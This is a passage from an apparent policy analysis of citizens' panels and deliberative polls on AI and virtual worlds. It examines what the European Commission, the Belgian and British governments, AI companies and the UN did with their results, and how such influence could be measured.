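The nearest case is America in One Room: The Youth Vote, a July 2024 poll of 430 first-time American voters. AI was on the agenda together with the economy and taxes (Stanford FSI, *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data on First-Time Voters*, 2024). The organisers surveyed participants again before and after that year's election. Siu reports in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* that some changes of opinion persisted. Participants were more aware of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate social media, and still preferred education to regulation as a way to protect young users. But this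 software already existed, and participants could keep forming opinions about it every day. People who have discussed an imaginary system don't encounter it afterwards, so their new views could fade faster, or last longer because nothing happens to contradict them.

A follow-up would be more useful if it tested why opinions fade. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy Schlemmer (2022) describe a Hungarian deliberative poll whose organisers questioned the participants and a control sample about their knowledge and opinions a year later. Organisers of a poll on AI could do the same, but first give a random third of the participants a one-page summary of the arguments from both sides, another third the original scenario, and the rest nothing.

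Suppose support for licensing AI agents rose from 40 to 60 per cent at the event, but a year later has fallen to 44 per cent among participants who got no reminder. If support is 58 per cent among those who reread the arguments, participants reach much the same judgement whenever they have the reasons in front of them, and a minister could reasonably rely on it. If support is only 45 per cent among those who reread the arguments but 58 per cent among those who reread the story, the minister has learned mainly that the story still persuades people.

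## What governments and companies have done with the results

Organisers often call a mini-public influential when officials have only accepted a copy of its report. There are four degrees of use:

- **Received:** officials have the result and may have thanked people for it.
- **Answered:** they have said which parts they accept or reject, and why.
- **Cited:** they mention it in a later document or speech.
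- **Changed a decision:** they did something they would not otherwise have done.

Officials can cite advice without ever answering it. They can also drop a plan because of advice they never mention.

### A European panel on virtual worlds

The European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds is unusually well documented. Between February and April 2023, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, brought together 140 randomly selected people from all 27 member states for three weekends. It asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", meaning lasting 3D environments where people could work, learn and socialise. Much of this technology did not exist yet, so participants visited an exhibition of examples and held their online session on a virtual-worlds platform. As in the Brussels jury, the question was worded as if the technology was coming.

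The panel agreed on eight principles and 23 recommendations. Eleven weeks after its last session, the European Commission published a strategy with ten actions, *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023). The Commission later wrote, in *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action*, that the recommendations had "directly inspired" this strategy, but it claimed less at the time. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023) named five recommendations that the strategy addressed and a sixth, on digital identity, that other work was already covering. It discussed the rest only in general terms.

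| What the citizens recommended | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Free information for everyone, on a European platform | A toolbox on people's rights and on managing their identities, data and virtual property |
| Research on health effects, which companies selling the technology would have to join | EU support for research on health effects, with no such duty for companies |
| Compulsory courses for teachers, leading to an EU certificate | Training for specialists and content creators, but no action on training teachers |
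| An international police body for virtual worlds, and an EU body to certify them | Neither |

The toolbox is the decision that the panel most likely changed, because the Commission described it as a response to the panel. Officials listed the recommendation on teacher training as addressed but, oddly, not the one for an information platform. The Commission also took up health, but left out the part of the recommendation that companies would have disliked.

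The panel's first principle was that using virtual worlds should be a free choice, "without disadvantages for those who are not participating". The Commission promised to promote all eight principles, but it shortened this one to "freedom of choice". None of its ten actions would help someone whose town hall moved all its appointments into a virtual office. Checking only whether the eight principles appear in the strategy would miss this gap. Officials also wrote that "user acceptance" had emerged from the panel as crucial. Some participants did want workers to accept the technology, but that is very different from asking for a right to stay out of it.

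### A Belgian vision without recommendations

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government asked 60 Belgians chosen by lot how AI should develop in Europe. Over three weekends, they saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, chose their own themes and wrote nine messages. The presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains that the organisers wanted a vision rather than a list of recommendations because technical advice could soon be obsolete.

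This probably made the text last longer, but it also made its influence harder to trace. One message was that AI must help people without replacing them. A government could say this about almost any employment policy, so it would be hard to show whether the government had followed the panel or ignored it.

The members were more definite where they disagreed with existing law. They wanted stricter rules than those in the EU's AI Act on deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) and on the role of humans in decisions made with AI, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* by Missions Publiques, the company that helped run the panel. They also found too little in EU policy about AI's effect on the environment, according to Press Club Brussels. The panel came too late to change the Act, which negotiators had already agreed, and was meant to inform the Commission's AI strategy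 for the following five years.

The panel's members asked for a follow-up and wrote that they now expected decision-makers "to do their share of the work". The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* records that when they presented their conclusions on 25 May 2024, the Belgian prime minister replied, "Now it is up to us to continue the work". National and European elections followed two weeks later, so much of that work fell to other politicians. The government received the panel's work warmly, but there does not seem to be a published reply that goes through the nine messages.

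### British scenarios that went out of date

The British government has made more use of its AI scenarios than of the public's reactions to them. According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the 2023 set to stress-test policies. The office's introduction to the new set, published in June 2026, does not include an example of a policy that changed as a result.

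To stress-test a policy, officials ask how it would perform in each scenario. Suppose a department plans to retrain 50,000 office workers a year. In a 2026 scenario called Slow Burn, AI mainly displaces junior staff in a few sectors, so the plan might be enough. In another, Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030, and the plan would be overwhelmed. Without knowing which scenario is more likely, the department could prepare a larger programme that starts automatically if job losses pass a certain level.

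The office rewrote the scenarios because AI, investment in it and international politics had all changed so much. It cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

The officials thought their original uncertainties were still broadly right, but they replaced the evidence behind them and wrote five new stories. They separated job losses from how widely people use AI, since a technology can spread without putting many people out of work. They also changed what the scores mean, so the lowest capability score now describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

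In the 2023 workshops, members of the public liked the scenario AI Disappoints best. The new set doesn't include it. The closest scenario is Slow Burn, in which AI writes nearly all computer code by 2030 and hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters. People who chose AI Disappoints because jobs survived might choose Slow Burn for the same reason, but confirming this would require asking them.

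The office does not seem to have done so. It lists desk research, expert workshops and peer review as its methods for the update, but no public workshops. Yet the public's behaviour matters a great deal in the new stories. In Slow Burn, for example, populist parties campaign against AI, and public opposition stops some organisations from adopting it. The office also warns that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. Officials and experts were therefore guessing at public reactions that they could have studied directly.

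### What AI companies changed

The best-known company experiments date from 2023, when AI models were far weaker. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views on how AI should behave. In January 2024 it announced a new team to build on their work, a decision about further research rather than its products.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a small research model on the most popular rules and compared it with one trained on the company's own constitution, a written set of principles for its models. The two sets shared roughly half their ideas. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at language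 and mathematics.

Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products. But when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the experiment. This small change is easier to trace than anything in the Commission's strategy, because the company's written list of principles from before the exercise did not include the new one.

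In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a similar but larger exercise. It had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers from AI models, then compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages of the document, which its staff use, and explained why it had not adopted other suggestions. Anthropic moved away from public input. Its staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. The companies in Stanford's forum on AI agents praised the results without naming anything they had changed.

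A company can rewrite a rule for a chatbot in weeks and test the effect, which a minister can rarely do with a law. But the companies also chose the questions, asking how a chatbot should behave. They did not let the public decide whether or how quickly to build a more powerful model.

### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, published its white paper on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. An accompanying collection of case studies covers more than 80 exercises and over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this week* (2026).

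In the white paper, the Citizens' Track on AI says the evidence is "clear" that ordinary people can take part in highly technical global discussions. The case studies show that a great many people have taken part in discussions about AI, with an average of about 2,500 per exercise. That is far more than a citizens' assembly can hold, so large consultations probably account for most of the total. The participant counts do not show what any government did afterwards.

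The campaign's most useful proposal is "docking points", places in the official process where decision-makers hear and consider what assemblies have concluded. For example, the UN could reserve a session for governments to respond to the assemblies' main findings. Without one, an assembly in Kampala could send its report to the UN and never learn whether anyone had read it.

The UN has let the campaign take part but does not seem to have accepted this proposal. Before the Dialogue, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) urged it to draw on the public's desire to be included. The launch of the white paper was an official side event. The main event had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

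In the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the abstract of the co-chairs' summary lists four areas of growing agreement. One includes stronger "multistakeholder engagement", but none mentions deliberation by citizens. The United Nations' *Save the Date* names the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community as the groups that join governments at the Dialogue. Citizens chosen by lot do not obviously belong to any of these groups, so a government could support multistakeholder engagement without hearing from them.

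On 31 July, the Citizens' Track on AI published feedback setting out practical steps that would help the next Dialogue support a citizens' track. Five coalitions of campaign groups issued their own recommendations the same day, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance discussions* reports that civil society groups also complained that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. Direct contact with governments is likely to be harder for a community assembly on another continent than it was for professional campaigners at the event.

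The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to it, but at the end of July it had no dedicated budget for its next steps, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026). In September it was still designing a toolkit for the assemblies. The Belgian project took seven months to run a single panel of 60 people, though community assemblies can be much simpler. The UN had not settled its plans by November either, when new co-chairs were working on a roadmap, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

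### Why influence is hard to show

Recommendations often resemble what officials already intended to do. The virtual worlds panel wanted the EU to be a pioneer in the field, and the Commission says it addressed this recommendation. But in March 2023, a month before the panel finished, EU heads of government had already called for the EU to stay at the forefront of the technology. The panel also wanted regular forums where companies, researchers and officials could work together, but the Commission had already launched a coalition with the industry in September 2022. The panel's proposal on digital identity was not new either.

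The panel's real influence is therefore smaller than the number of recommendations that officials took up:

recommendations adopted − recommendations they would have adopted anyway

The Commission listed six of the 23, or 26 per cent. If three of the six would have happened without the panel, that leaves three, or 13 per cent. Even that figure assumes that nobody in the Commission was already planning to fund research on health effects. The list also omits the toolbox, which the panel may have influenced more than anything listed.

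Commission experts helped the panel with its work, so some of the agreement between citizens and officials may reflect ideas that participants learned from the people they were advising. That agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that the plans have public support.

Officials could make their claims about a panel's influence much easier to check by writing down their plans before the panel meets and giving a dated copy to an outside body. After making their final decision, they would publish the copy and explain each difference between the two. This would cost very little. It would also give the panel credit for any plan that officials abandoned because of its advice, which outsiders would otherwise rarely see.

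Rapid progress in AI makes it harder to decide when to consult the public. The virtual worlds panel's advice was still current when the Commission used it, because the strategy was already in its work programme for that year. However, officials who are about to publish a strategy have little time to rethink it. If they consult people much earlier, the public has a better chance of changing the plan, but the scenario and the advice may both be out of date by the time anyone acts. The organisers in Belgium dealt with this by asking for general principles, which are harder to connect to any decision. Officials could instead ask for specific advice early, then return to the same people with an updated scenario before making the final choice.

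### Which uses the record supports

Mini-publics are good at finding concerns that officials or companies have overlooked. The sample does not have to be representative for this, because a single participant can notice that a plan offers nothing to people who want to stay out of virtual worlds. Officials can judge the concern on its merits, whether it came up in a discussion of current technology or of a far-fetched scenario. Anthropic's principle on disability rights came from an exercise of this kind.

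The British experience supports using scenarios to test policies, although the evidence would be stronger if it included a policy that a department had improved by using them. Members of the public could help by deciding what counts as failure. For example, a department might consider its retraining scheme a success if most participants found work within a year. People who had lost their jobs might tell officials that they could not pay their rent for that long, which would be a reason to change the scheme in every scenario.

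Participants can also explain how they would resolve a conflict between two values. The virtual worlds panel accepted that a complete ban on using personal data would badly damage companies' ability to compete, so it recommended requiring clear consent before people enter a virtual space, perhaps through a door whose colour shows how much sensitive data they would share. The participants also thought people should be able to hide their identity for entertainment but not when transferring money. A minister can use these answers even if the door turns out to be a bad idea, because the reasoning shows what the participants were willing to give up and what they wanted in return.

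The record does not support treating percentages from these exercises as a mandate. The Belgian members approved their messages almost unanimously, but they were voting on whether to include each message in the report, which is much easier to accept than a law. The organisers also reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25 to give young people more influence. This is a good way to hear from new voters, but it makes the results a poor measure of national opinion.

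One result from the Belgian panel's questionnaire could mislead if quoted alone. Members' average agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 out of 5 before the panel to 1.5 afterwards, which a minister could cite as proof that informed citizens are not worried about their jobs. But in the text they wrote together, the same people warned of rising unemployment, lower pay and workers who could not retrain, and asked the EU to prepare for all of it.
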